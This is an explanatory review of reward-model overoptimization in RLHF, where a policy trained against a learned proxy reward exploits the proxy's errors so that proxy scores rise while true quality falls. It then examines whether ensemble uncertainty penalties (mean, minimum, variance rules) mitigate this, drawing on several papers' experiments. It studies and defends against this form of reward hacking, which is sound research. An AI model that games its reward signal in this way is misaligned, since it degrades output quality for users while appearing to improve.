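# Do uncertainty penalties reduce reward-model overoptimization? The experimental evidence

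## Background: the gap between proxy and gold reward, and how it is measured

Reward-model overoptimization is a failure that can occur in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method for training language models. In RLHF, people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns from their choices to give any response a numerical score, and the developer then trains the language model to score well. At first the responses improve as the score rises. If training goes on long enough, the score keeps rising but the responses get worse, because the reward model imperfectly copies human judgment and training begins to favor responses that it scores too highly.

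Proxy reward is the score from the learned reward model that training optimizes. Gold reward is the score from a stronger judge that stands in for true quality. Overoptimization is the stage at which proxy reward still rises while gold reward falls. One proposed remedy is an uncertainty penalty, which lowers the proxy score wherever it seems uncertain. The usual measure of uncertainty is disagreement among several reward models, called an ensemble, that score the same response. Testing whether such a penalty works requires tracking both proxy and gold reward.

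### Preference data and the Bradley-Terry model

Each entry in a preference dataset has a prompt, two responses, and a label for the response a person preferred. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), the prompt asks who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source, and the annotator preferred GPT-4's answer.

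Turning such choices into scores takes an assumption about how choices arise, and nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. It gives each response y to a prompt x a hidden reward r(x, y) and makes the chance that a person prefers response A to response B depend only on the difference:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z).

Two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred, while a lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73 percent chance and a lead of 2 gives it 88 percent. To fit a reward model, the developer modifies a pretrained language model to output a single number and adjusts its weights to minimize −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) over the dataset. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) did this at OpenAI in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, using models of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, and released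 64,832 human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts.

Under this formula, adding the same constant to every score changes no predicted preference, so the data cannot determine where zero lies. Two reward models can differ by 3 points on every response and still predict the same preferences. This matters for ensembles because comparing the members' raw scores is not very informative until they are given a common zero.

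The scores also inherit random and systematic errors. In the summarization project, labelers agreed with the researchers on 77 percent of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with one another on 73 percent, so the labels are noisy. Length bias is a systematic error. When labelers improved a summary by making it shorter, human judges preferred the edited version 76.4 percent of the time, but the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored it higher only 62.6 percent of the time.

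### Best-of-n sampling, PPO and the KL penalty

Two methods of optimizing against a reward model recur throughout this literature. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses to a prompt from the language model and returns the one with the highest proxy reward, without changing the model's weights. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the weights in many small steps, each of which makes high-scoring responses more likely. For both methods, researchers call the resulting probability distribution over responses a policy.

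Researchers measure how far optimization has gone by the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting policy. This divergence is the average, over responses from the optimized policy, of log(new probability / old probability), and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* describes a special case in which the optimized policy samples from the starting policy until a response falls in a chosen set. The divergence is then minus the logarithm of the set's probability under the starting policy, so keeping only the best 1 percent of responses corresponds to about 4.6 nats.

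PPO usually runs with a KL penalty, a charge for drifting away from the starting policy. The reward becomes

r(x, y) − τ log[π(y | x) / π_init(y | x)],

where π is the current policy, π_init the starting one, and τ the strength of the charge. Stiennon and colleagues gave it two purposes: to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and to keep its outputs close to those on which the reward model had trained.

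The KL penalty is the obvious alternative to an uncertainty penalty, but it penalizes departures from the starting policy at the same rate whether or not the reward model scores the new responses accurately. *Catastrophic Goodhart* also shows theoretically that when reward-model errors are light-tailed, meaning that huge errors are vanishingly rare, loosening the KL penalty can yield arbitrarily high true utility. When the errors are heavy-tailed, some policies earn arbitrarily high proxy reward but are no better than the base model. An uncertainty penalty would penalize only the bad departures if uncertainty were high for those and low for the good ones.

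### Why optimization selects for errors

Suppose that proxy reward equals gold reward plus independent random noise. Picking the response with the highest proxy reward then picks partly for quality and partly for lucky noise. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work this out for normally distributed rewards and noise. The expected gold reward of a response rises with its proxy reward at a rate of

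Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)).

With equal variances, half of each apparent gain in proxy reward is real, so gold reward still rises. Noise of this kind opens a gap between proxy and gold reward but can never make gold reward fall.

Gold reward does fall in experiments, so there must be another cause. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to the reward model scoring outputs unlike those it was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model learns that length is good, and optimization then produces answers much longer than any in the training data, where the rule no longer holds. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes the results in practice as wordy, confident, unhelpful answers and repetitions of rare tokens that happen to trigger quirks of the reward model.

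One prompt from Gao and colleagues' data shows selection at work on a small scale. The prompt was a riddle: what is full of holes but still holds water? The best of 10 responses, according to a proxy with 12 million parameters, was "A sponge", with a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about a tornado stirring up winds full of debris, with a proxy reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. Ninety more draws gave the proxy's errors ninety more chances, and one of them beat the right answer. (At n = 30,000 the winner was a pothole, which the gold model liked better than the sponge. Single prompts are erratic, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many.)

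Training several reward models on the same comparisons pushes them to agree where there is data, but their scores may diverge elsewhere, which is where optimization leads. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, argue that an uncertainty penalty, which lowers a response's reward when the models disagree about it, stops the policy from exploiting one faulty model. Averaging the scores doesn't guarantee this. Suppose five reward models score one response 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, and all five score another response 1.5. The mean favors the first response, 2.0 to 1.5, because of a single outlier, and even a modest penalty for disagreement reverses the order. The argument depends on the models making different mistakes, since an error that all five share causes no disagreement.

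### A gold model in place of human judges

Stiennon and colleagues had already observed overoptimization with human judges. They trained PPO policies against an early version of their reward model, with KL penalties ranging from strong to weak, and asked labelers to compare the policies' summaries with reference summaries. Labelers preferred the policies' summaries more often after light optimization. With heavier optimization, human preference fell below the reward model's predictions, and at the heaviest, the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference.

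Each point on that curve required a new batch of human comparisons, which makes it hard to map the curve in detail or to repeat the experiment with ten variants of a penalty. Gao and colleagues, also at OpenAI, replaced the human judges with a "gold" model, a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, which had trained GPT-3 models to follow instructions.

1. A policy wrote pairs of responses to the same prompts, and the gold model scored them.
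2. The response with the higher gold score got the "preferred" label, with no randomness. This gave 100,000 synthetic comparisons, of which the researchers held back 10 percent for validation.
3. Proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters trained on these labels.
4. Best-of-n sampling or PPO optimized a policy, of 1.2 billion parameters in the main runs, against one proxy. The PPO runs used no KL penalty except in the experiment that tested it.
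5. The gold model scored the results. The researchers shifted each reward model's scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to unit variance.

The gold model defines true reward in this setup, so researchers can measure true reward at any point by running the model. Most experiments on uncertainty penalties use the same setup. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that it captures the mismatch between the proxy and the labels but misses the mismatch between the labels and what people actually want. They also warned that results might not transfer to human judges, because reward models correlate substantially with one another. Success in such a test therefore shows that a penalty can limit overoptimization of a small reward model, as measured by a larger one.

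### The fitted curves

Gao and colleagues found that two short formulas describe how gold reward R changes with optimization. Both use d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

Best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α governs the early rise and β the later decline, and both vary by method and proxy. Setting the derivative to zero puts the best-of-n peak at d = α/(2β), a KL divergence of α²/(4β²), with height α²/(4β). The reinforcement learning peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), with height β·e^(α/β − 1). Because of the exponential, this peak is very sensitive to the ratio of the coefficients. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, it occurs at a KL divergence of 7.4 nats, and reducing β to 0.4 moves it to 20.1 nats.

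Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it correctly predicted the results of a later experiment up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The reinforcement learning formula has weaker support. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it cannot be right near that point, but they kept it because the alternatives they tried extrapolated worse or needed an extra parameter.

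The rise-and-fall pattern is robust, but later work on other methods suggests some caution about which curve describes it best, and the choice matters for extrapolation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train on preferences directly, with no separate reward model, and used win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of gold reward. The reinforcement learning formula fitted well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well.

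Larger proxies did better. As the proxy grew, the coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of its parameter count, and β fell. Policy size mattered less than one might expect, since policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their gold peak at almost the same KL divergence. In this setup, the KL penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy reward at a given divergence with no measurable gain in gold reward, so it had the same effect as stopping the run early. Gao and colleagues added that this result could be especially sensitive to hyperparameters, so it is not settled.

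More preference data helped too, but below about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance, and Gao and colleagues found no clean law for how α and β depend on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, studied the effect of data with newer and larger models, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold reward grew roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Over this 500-fold range of data, √(log M) rises by only 40 percent. The fits were good (R² from 0.947 to 0.992) and clearly better than those for growth in proportion to M or √M, but for the smallest proxy, log M fit almost as well as √(log M).

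Aouad and colleagues also proved a ceiling, in a simplified model where gold rewards are independent normal variables with standard deviation σ. With a divergence budget of K nats, no policy can gain more than σ√(2K) over the starting policy. M comparisons set a second limit, because they involve at most 2M responses and give no information about any others. Together the two limits read

gain ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

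where p is the share of all responses that are candidates for a given prompt. The bound holds however one processes the comparisons, so within this model an ensemble trained on the same M labels faces the same ceiling as a single reward model. A penalty can bring the policy closer to what the data support, and it cannot add information that the data lack. Real reward models do generalize from one response to similar ones, which the model rules out, so the bound is better read as a reason for modest expectations than as a numerical limit.

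### Measuring best-of-n: the KL formula

Best-of-n is popular in these experiments partly because its KL divergence needs no measurement. The standard formula is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from the original policy can be calculated by ranking every possible response by proxy reward. A response's position in the ranking, u, runs from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. For a random response, u is spread evenly over that range, and for the best of n it has density n·u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average of log(n·u^(n−1)) under that density, which equals log n − (n − 1)/n.

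The formula gives 3.2 nats at n = 64, 5.9 at n = 1,000, 8.4 at n = 12,500 and 10.0 at n = 60,000. Each additional nat requires about 2.7 times as many samples, so extending the curve soon takes a lot of compute. Coste and colleagues stopped at 12,500 responses for each of 1,000 prompts, which took about 700 hours to generate and score on A100 GPUs. Three years later, Aouad and colleagues stopped at n = 8,192, or 8.0 nats.

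Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which many papers present as exact, is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. The best-of-n policy can do no more than choose the better output every time, so its KL divergence from the original model never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The approximation is good when every response is so improbable that n draws almost never repeat one (roughly, when n² times the largest response probability is far below 1). Long free-form answers usually meet that condition, but short factual answers may not, so a plot for a short-answer task can overstate how far optimization went. The error matters less when comparing two penalties at the same n than when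 interpreting the absolute numbers, because the horizontal axis only relabels n.

KL divergences, measured in nats, are not directly comparable between best-of-n and reinforcement learning, because PPO needs far more divergence to get the same effect. In Gao and colleagues' runs, both the improvement and the decline came at larger KL values with PPO than with best-of-n. Coste and colleagues plotted PPO runs out to 150 nats and best-of-n to 8.4. Gao and colleagues point out that a policy can drift in ways unrelated to reward, which increases KL without changing the proxy or gold score. Plotting gold reward against proxy reward brought the results of the two methods much closer together.

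### Measuring best-of-n: one pool of samples

The gold reward of best-of-n sampling has to be measured, and the simplest method is wasteful. Each estimate at n = 1,000 requires drawing 1,000 responses, recording the gold reward of the one with the highest proxy reward, and discarding the rest before starting over. Gao and colleagues used a better estimator from *WebGPT* (2021), an OpenAI paper on a model that answers questions using a web browser. This method draws a single pool of N responses to a prompt and averages the gold reward of the proxy's top choice over every possible subset of size n.

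Nobody has to enumerate the subsets. Sort the pool by proxy reward from worst to best. The response in position i wins exactly those subsets whose other n − 1 members all come from the i − 1 responses below it. Its gold reward therefore gets the weight

C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The weighted sum is an unbiased estimate, and the same pool serves for every n up to N.

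An invented pool of four responses shows how the estimate can rise and then fall as n grows. Suppose their gold rewards are 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.3, in order from lowest to highest proxy reward. At n = 1 every response has equal weight and the estimate is 0.45. At n = 2 the weights are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6, which gives 0.53. At n = 3 the estimate is back to 0.45, and at n = 4 only the response with the highest proxy reward counts, which gives 0.30.

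The method is especially well suited to studying penalties because a new penalty only reorders the pool, so a researcher can test dozens of settings without generating more responses. However, the estimate becomes less reliable as n grows, and any decline in gold reward would appear at large n. At n = N, the estimate depends on only one response per prompt.

Gold reward does not have to come from a larger model. *WebGPT* used a second reward model, trained on a separate split of the data, whose scores predicted human preference well up to n = 64. According to the paper, these scores would probably become too optimistic at larger n, because optimizing against one reward model eventually also exploits errors in the other.

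### A later peak, a higher peak, or no decline in range

A claim that a penalty "mitigates overoptimization" can rest on any of three results: gold reward peaks later, so one can optimize further before quality drops; it peaks higher, so the best reachable policy is better; or it doesn't decline within the tested range. If the user would have stopped at the peak anyway, only a higher peak gives them a better model. A later peak gives a margin of safety to people who can't tell where the peak is, which in practice is most people, since gold reward is usually unavailable outside an experiment. A result with no observed decline is compatible with a later peak, a higher peak, or both, but gold reward could still fall just beyond the tested range.

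This table shows the difference using the best-of-n formula with invented coefficients. The last column is the gold reward at 8.4 nats, where a test with n = 12,500 would stop.

| Invented case | α | β | Peak at | Height of peak | Gold reward at 8.4 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 1 | 0.20 | 6.25 nats (n ≈ 1,400) | 1.25 | 1.22 |
| Penalty A | 1 | 0.15 | 11.1 nats (n ≈ 180,000) | 1.67 | 1.64 |
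| Penalty B | 0.866 | 0.15 | 8.3 nats (n ≈ 11,300) | 1.25 | 1.25 |

Penalty A delays the decline in gold reward until 11.1 nats, beyond the range of the experiment. Gold reward is still rising when the test ends, so the researchers would see no overoptimization and might report that the penalty had eliminated it. Penalty A is still useful, because its gold reward curve is higher throughout. Penalty B would also show no decline, and its final gold reward would be above the unpenalized one, but its best policy is no better than what early stopping achieves without a penalty.

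In the row without a penalty, gold reward has fallen only from 1.25 to 1.22 by 8.4 nats, a drop of less than 3 percent that sampling noise could hide. Unless the unpenalized control clearly declines, a flat curve for the penalized version is not evidence that the penalty reduces overoptimization. The cutoff also affects work on scaling. Aouad and colleagues took the highest gold reward on a grid that ends at n = 8,192, so for any proxy whose gold reward was still rising there, the true peak is higher than the one they recorded.

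PPO runs are usually cut off after a set number of training steps, and a penalty can change how far the policy moves in each step. After the same number of steps, a penalized run may have reached a much smaller KL divergence and ended before its gold reward would have begun to decline. A fair comparison therefore needs the gold reward of both runs at equal divergence as well as at equal steps. One could also fit α and β to the observed part of a penalized curve and estimate where its unobserved peak would be. Gao and colleagues successfully extrapolated from 6 to 10 nats, which gives this approach some support for best-of-n with a single reward model, but they fitted no curves to penalized rewards.

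## Turning several scores into one penalized reward

An ensemble of k reward models gives each response k scores, but best-of-n sampling and PPO can optimize only one number. A combination rule turns the scores into that number and determines how much disagreement among the models lowers it. Here, r₁ to r_k are the scores for one response, μ is their mean, s² is their variance (the average squared distance from the mean) and s is their standard deviation.

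### Five rules and an example

Coste and colleagues tested three rules: the mean μ; the minimum, which they call worst-case optimization; and μ − λs², which they call uncertainty-weighted optimization. The coefficient λ sets the strength of the penalty. *Helping or Herding?*, a 2023 Google paper by Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, also tried the median and μ − s, the mean minus one standard deviation.

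Suppose five reward models score two responses to the same prompt. Response A gets 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.2 and 1.8. Response B gets 1.0, 1.2, 4.5, 1.1 and 3.2. Three of the models score A about a point higher than B, and the other two score B higher, by 2.6 and 1.4 points.

| Rule | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.0 | 2.2 | B |
| Median | 2.0 | 1.2 | A |
| Minimum | 1.8 | 1.0 | A |
| Mean − 0.5 × variance | 1.99 | 1.21 | A |
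| Mean − 0.1 × variance | 1.998 | 2.001 | B |
| Mean − standard deviation | 1.86 | 0.79 | A |

The mean is the right choice if the models' errors are independent and as likely to be positive as negative, because such errors tend to cancel, but a single outlier can skew it.

Using the median relies on most of the models being roughly right. Two of the five can be far off without moving it outside the range of the other three. But it isn't really an uncertainty penalty, because disagreement alone does not lower it. For scores of 1, 1, 4, 4 and 4, the median is 4, while the mean is 2.8.

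The minimum is safe only if at least one model does not overrate the response. Coste and colleagues liked that it has no coefficient to tune, but warned that it can be too conservative. A single model that scores a good response too low is enough to give it a low reward. The penalty also gets larger as the ensemble grows. If the scores are normally distributed, the lowest of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of ten is 1.54 below.

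Subtracting the variance or the standard deviation assumes that the spread of the scores indicates how wrong they are. Because the variance is a squared quantity, it penalizes small disagreements very little and large ones heavily. B's variance is 99 times A's, but its standard deviation is about 10 times A's.

Under both penalties, raising one model's score can lower the reward. If the third model raised its score for B from 4.5 to 5.5, the mean would rise from 2.2 to 2.4, but the penalized reward at λ = 0.5 would fall from 1.21 to 0.87. With the variance rule, this happens whenever the score being raised is already more than 1/(2λ) above the mean. The larger penalty helps if the high score is a mistake, but the rule can also reject a response that every model rates at least as highly as the alternative. At λ = 0.5, a response with scores of 2, 2, 2, 2 and 6 gets a reward of 1.52 and loses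 to one with five scores of 2.

### λ depends on the scale of the scores

If every score doubles, the mean doubles but the variance quadruples, which has the same effect on the ranking as doubling λ. At λ = 0.1, B narrowly beats A on the original scores. After doubling, A wins 3.99 to 3.60, although each model still gives the same response the higher score. The other four rules don't have this problem, because their results double along with the scores.

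Bradley-Terry training partly fixes the scale of the scores, since a lead of 1 means a 73 percent chance of being preferred. But the scale that fits best depends on the labels. In some experiments, Coste and colleagues mislabeled 25 percent of the comparisons to imitate disagreement among human raters. The best prediction for any new pair is then a 75 percent chance that the better response is labeled as preferred, which corresponds to a lead of log 3, or about 1.1. If a gold model labels every pair without noise, there is no such ceiling, and larger leads keep improving the fit as long as they favor the better response.

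The same λ can therefore produce a strong penalty with one ensemble and a weak one with another, so a published value is hard to interpret without knowing the spread of the scores it applied to. One partial remedy is to divide all the scores by a common number, such as their standard deviation over responses from the starting policy, before applying λ.

The definition of variance can matter too. Coste and colleagues divide the sum of squared distances by k. *RewardUQ* (2026), an ETH Zurich comparison of uncertainty estimates for reward models, divides by k − 1, which makes the variance of five scores 25 percent larger. With that divisor, B's reward at λ = 0.1 drops from 2.001 to 1.95, which is below A's.

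### Each model can add its own constant to every prompt

Because Bradley-Terry training compares only responses to the same prompt, the arbitrary constant in each reward model's scores can differ from one prompt to the next. Eisenstein and colleagues write this as

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + C(x),

where C(x) can be any function of the prompt.

Suppose the third model's scores for the example prompt were all 3 points lower. A now gets 2.0, 2.1, −1.1, 2.2 and 1.8, while B gets 1.0, 1.2, 1.5, 1.1 and 3.2. Every model still predicts exactly the same preference between A and B. But the minimum is now −1.1 for A and 1.0 for B, so B wins under the minimum rule. B also wins under the variance rule at λ = 0.5, by 1.27 to 0.61. Both means fall by 0.6, so the shift cannot change which response has the higher mean.

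If the constants vary much more between models than scores vary between responses, the minimum is always the score from the model with the lowest constant, and the median is the score from the model with the middle constant. Either way, the policy optimizes against a single reward model. This is why Eisenstein and colleagues call the minimum and median meaningless unless training fixes the constants. The variance is also unreliable, because it mixes differences between constants with real disagreement about the responses.

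Their remedy is an extra term in the training loss that pulls the two scores in each comparison toward a sum of zero:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) + η · [r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻)]²

Here y⁺ is the preferred response, y⁻ is the rejected one, and η is a small positive number (0.01 in their experiments). The original loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, and the new term depends only on their sum, so the two do not conflict for a single pair. For example, if a difference of 2 fits the data, scores of 1 and −1 satisfy both terms, but scores of 6 and 4 satisfy only the original loss.

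The centering term in *Helping or Herding?* appears to have the wrong sign. The paper adds it to a log-likelihood that training maximizes, which would push the sum of rewards away from zero, contrary to the stated purpose. *RewardUQ* correctly adds the term to the loss. It describes centering as crucial because constant offsets in the rewards inflate the standard deviation and make the uncertainty estimates poorly calibrated, and it notes that people often overlook this step.

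Training software may also omit the step. Hugging Face's *Reward Modeling*, a documentation page for the TRL training library, lists the term as an option called center_rewards_coefficient, with a recommended value of 0.01. The option is off by default, so someone who trains five reward models with the default settings and takes the minimum score may run into this problem.

Hugging Face also mentions the common practice of subtracting a model's average score. Subtracting one average for the whole dataset removes an offset that all prompts share, but not offsets that differ between prompts. With best-of-n, one can instead subtract each model's average over the responses to the same prompt, which requires no extra scoring. This is a useful check even after training with the extra term, since that term acts only on the training comparisons and cannot guarantee centered scores on new prompts.

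### One formula that contains three of the rules

These rules began as heuristics. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derived the mean, the minimum and the variance rule from a single formula.

They start with a probability distribution over the possible rewards of a response. For an ensemble, the simplest choice gives each of the k scores a weight of 1/k. Now imagine an adversary who can change the weights to q₁, …, q_k to make the average score as low as possible, but who must pay β times the KL divergence between the new weights and the old ones. (This β is unrelated to the β in Gao and colleagues' curves.) The effective reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

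minimum over q of Σ qᵢrᵢ + β Σ qᵢ log(kqᵢ), with the weights adding up to 1.

Four steps give the answer.

1. At the minimum, moving a little weight from one score to another cannot reduce the total. This requires rᵢ + β log(kqᵢ) to equal the same number, c, for every i.
2. Solving for the weights gives qᵢ = (1/k) · e^((c − rᵢ)/β), so low scores get more weight.
3. The weights must add up to 1, which fixes c = −β log[(1/k) Σ e^(−rᵢ/β)].
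4. The adversary's total is Σ qᵢ[rᵢ + β log(kqᵢ)]. Every bracket equals c, so the total is c.

The effective reward is therefore

−β log E[e^(−r/β)],

where E is the average over the original distribution. At β = 1, the adversary moves 95 percent of the weight for B onto the three models that scored it near 1, and B's effective reward is 1.56. A's scores nearly agree, so changing the weights achieves little, and A gets 1.99.

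The penalty depends on assuming an adversary. Hahami and colleagues show that a Bayesian calculation, which treats e^(r/β) as proportional to the chance that a response is optimal and averages over the uncertainty, gives +β log E[e^(r/β)] instead. Under that formula uncertainty raises the reward, and at β = 1 B scores 3.21 and A scores 2.01. Uncertainty alone is therefore no reason to lower a reward. The reason to penalize it is that optimization tends to find responses that a reward model overrates.

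The value of β determines which rule the pessimistic formula resembles. When β is very large, e^(−r/β) is close to 1 − r/β, so its average is close to 1 − μ/β. The logarithm of that is close to −μ/β, and multiplying by −β gives approximately the mean, μ. This happens because the penalty for changing the weights is so large that the adversary leaves them almost unchanged.

For small β, it helps to take the lowest score, r_min, outside the logarithm:

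r_min − β log[(1/k) Σ e^(−(rᵢ − r_min)/β)].

As β shrinks toward zero, each score above the minimum contributes almost nothing to the sum, while each score at the minimum contributes 1. The logarithm therefore approaches a fixed number, and the correction, which is its product with β, goes to zero. This leaves only r_min, so the formula becomes worst-case optimization.

The variance rule comes from keeping one more term at large β. Since e^(−r/β) is approximately 1 − r/β + r²/(2β²), the logarithm of its average is approximately −μ/β + s²/(2β²). Multiplying by −β gives

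μ − s²/(2β),

which is uncertainty-weighted optimization with λ = 1/(2β). For a normal distribution all the later terms vanish and the result is exact, so the rule in effect assumes that the possible rewards of a response are normally distributed. The next table applies both versions to the example, with the variance divided by k.

| β | λ = 1/(2β) | A, exact | B, exact | B, variance rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
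| 100 | 0.005 | 2.00 | 2.19 | 2.19 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 2.00 | 2.01 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.99 | 1.56 | 1.21 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.98 | 1.35 | 0.21 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 1.92 | 1.12 | −7.74 |

The gap at β = 1 arises because B's scores are lopsided, with a cluster near 1 and two much higher values, and the variance rule penalizes distance above the mean as heavily as distance below it. The next term in the series, the average cubed deviation from the mean divided by 6β², corrects part of this and raises B from 1.21 to 1.51.

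At β = 0.5 the variance rule gives B a reward of 0.21, although no model scored it below 1.0. No weighted average of the five scores could be that low. The exact formula always gives a reward between the minimum and the mean of the scores, and raising any one score can only raise that reward.

Hahami and colleagues nevertheless recommend the variance rule as the default for small ensembles, because a handful of scores provides little information about the shape of a distribution beyond its mean and variance. Even the variance estimate is rough, with a typical relative error of about 71 percent for five models. The exact formula has sampling problems too: its estimates from a few scores are too high on average, and when β is small a single very low score can dominate the result. But their recommended variance estimator divides by k − 1, and with that divisor B's reward at β = 1 is 0.96, already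 below its lowest score. The exact formula avoids such results and can be computed from the same five scores with almost no extra computation.

The derivation also suggests a way to set λ without tuning. For simplicity, Hahami and colleagues set the adversary's β equal to the coefficient of the KL penalty, called τ in the background section, so that λ = 1/(2τ). They acknowledge that the two coefficients serve different purposes and need not be equal. In earlier experiments, Coste and colleagues used λ = 0.5 and λ = 0.1, but many of their PPO runs had a KL coefficient of 0.01, for which this rule gives λ = 50. With that penalty, even A, whose scores are all within 0.2 of their average, falls from 2.0 to 1.0, and B falls to about −97. The exact formula at β = 0.01 gives 1.82 for A and 1.02 for B, which are close to the lowest score in each case.

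Hahami and colleagues suggest that a freely tuned λ may be compensating for badly calibrated variances, in which case their default would work only with better uncertainty estimates. They ran no language-model experiments to test this. Their only numerical example is an invented ensemble of ten reward models, in which eight give a suspect response a high score and two give it a low one.

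## Running the penalty in best-of-n sampling and PPO

In October 2023, Coste and colleagues published the first systematic test of ensemble penalties as a remedy for overoptimization in language models. The minimum and variance rules kept gold reward from declining under best-of-n sampling, and also under PPO when combined with a small KL penalty. But the experiments used small models and a single dataset, and much of the benefit came from averaging five reward models rather than from penalizing their disagreement.

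### The setup

The experiment follows Gao and colleagues' design with openly available models. The policy is a 1.4-billion-parameter model from Pythia, a family of language models. The proxy reward models, also built from Pythia, have 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters. The gold model is a 7-billion-parameter reward model from AlpacaFarm, a toolkit for simulating human feedback. It is about 160 times as large as the 44-million-parameter proxy, which most of the experiments use, but only about 5 times as large as the largest proxy.

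1. The researchers fine-tuned the policy and the proxies on 10,000 demonstrations of instruction following.
2. The policy wrote two responses to each of 46,000 instructions, and the gold model chose the better one.
3. The researchers kept one clean copy of these labels and made another in which they flipped 25 percent, because human annotators typically agree only 60 to 75 percent of the time.
4. They trained five reward models on identical data. The random seed changed only the initial values of the scoring layer and the order of the training examples.
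5. They optimized the policy against each reward model alone and against the combined scores of all five.

The combined score replaces a single reward model's score in both best-of-n sampling and PPO, so five reward models must score every response. Five 44-million-parameter models are together much smaller than the policy, but five of the largest total 6.5 billion parameters, more than four times the size of the policy they train.

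### Best-of-n results

With 44-million-parameter proxies, all three rules beat the average single reward model. At n = 12,500, the gold score was about 30 percent higher with clean labels and about 75 percent higher with noisy ones, though Coste and colleagues' abstract gives a maximum of 70 percent. Up to that n, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 8.4 nats, the gold score never declined under the minimum or variance rule, and it declined under the mean only with noisy labels.

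The clean-label result is weak evidence about overoptimization. Coste and colleagues found the problem hard to observe without label noise at the values of n they could feasibly run, so the penalties had little decline to prevent. The noisy-label result is a better test because performance declined with some single reward models and with the mean, but not with the penalized scores.

The percentages are hard to interpret because the zero of a reward scale is arbitrary. Suppose the single model ends at a gold score of 0.4 and the ensemble at 0.7, a gain of 75 percent. Adding 1 to every gold score leaves the gold model's preferences unchanged, but the gain is now from 1.4 to 1.7, or 21 percent. Subtracting 0.3 instead would make it 300 percent. A percentage is clearer when zero is the starting policy's average score, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments, because it then compares two improvements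 over the same starting point.

The percentages compare final scores, so they include both any rise in the peak score and the decline that the ensemble avoided. A developer who could choose the best n for a single reward model would gain less from the ensemble.

That baseline is also an average over five reward models that behaved differently. Among the models trained on clean labels, the one with the highest validation loss did not overoptimize, while others with lower losses did. A developer training a single reward model therefore can't tell from its validation loss whether it will overoptimize, and an ensemble gives some protection against a bad seed.

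### Win rates separate the penalty from the average

Coste and colleagues compared the final responses obtained with each ensemble to those obtained with the five single reward models, prompt by prompt, and counted how often the gold model scored the ensemble's response higher. This win rate does not depend on the zero point or scale of the gold scores. They set λ = 0.5 for the variance rule.

| Method, proxy size and labels | Mean | Minimum | Variance rule |
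|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n, 44M, clean | 54.9% | 57.1% | 57.2% |
| Best-of-n, 44M, noisy | 57.8% | 58.3% | 58.2% |
| Best-of-n, 7M, noisy | 57.7% | 58.8% | 61.3% |
| Best-of-n, 1.3B, noisy | 72.3% | 71.2% | 73.8% |
| PPO, 44M, clean | 58.1% | 59.4% | 60.2% |
| PPO, 44M, noisy | 60.2% | 62.2% | 63.0% |
| PPO, 7M, noisy | 50.8% | 57.9% | 59.0% |
| PPO, 1.3B, noisy | 56.2% | 62.9% | 63.1% |

The 75 percent gain in gold score corresponds to a win rate of about 58 percent, where 50 percent would mean no difference. If the score differences are normally distributed, their average is only about a fifth of their standard deviation. The improvement is real, but a reader comparing individual answers would often prefer the one from the single reward model.

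Most of the best-of-n benefit comes from averaging. With the largest proxies, the mean, which does not penalize disagreement, wins 72.3 percent of comparisons, and the variance rule adds only 1.5 points. With the 44-million-parameter proxies and noisy labels, the variance rule leads by 0.4 points. The mean's gold reward had started to fall in that experiment, but the decline was still negligible at n = 12,500, though it could matter more at larger n.

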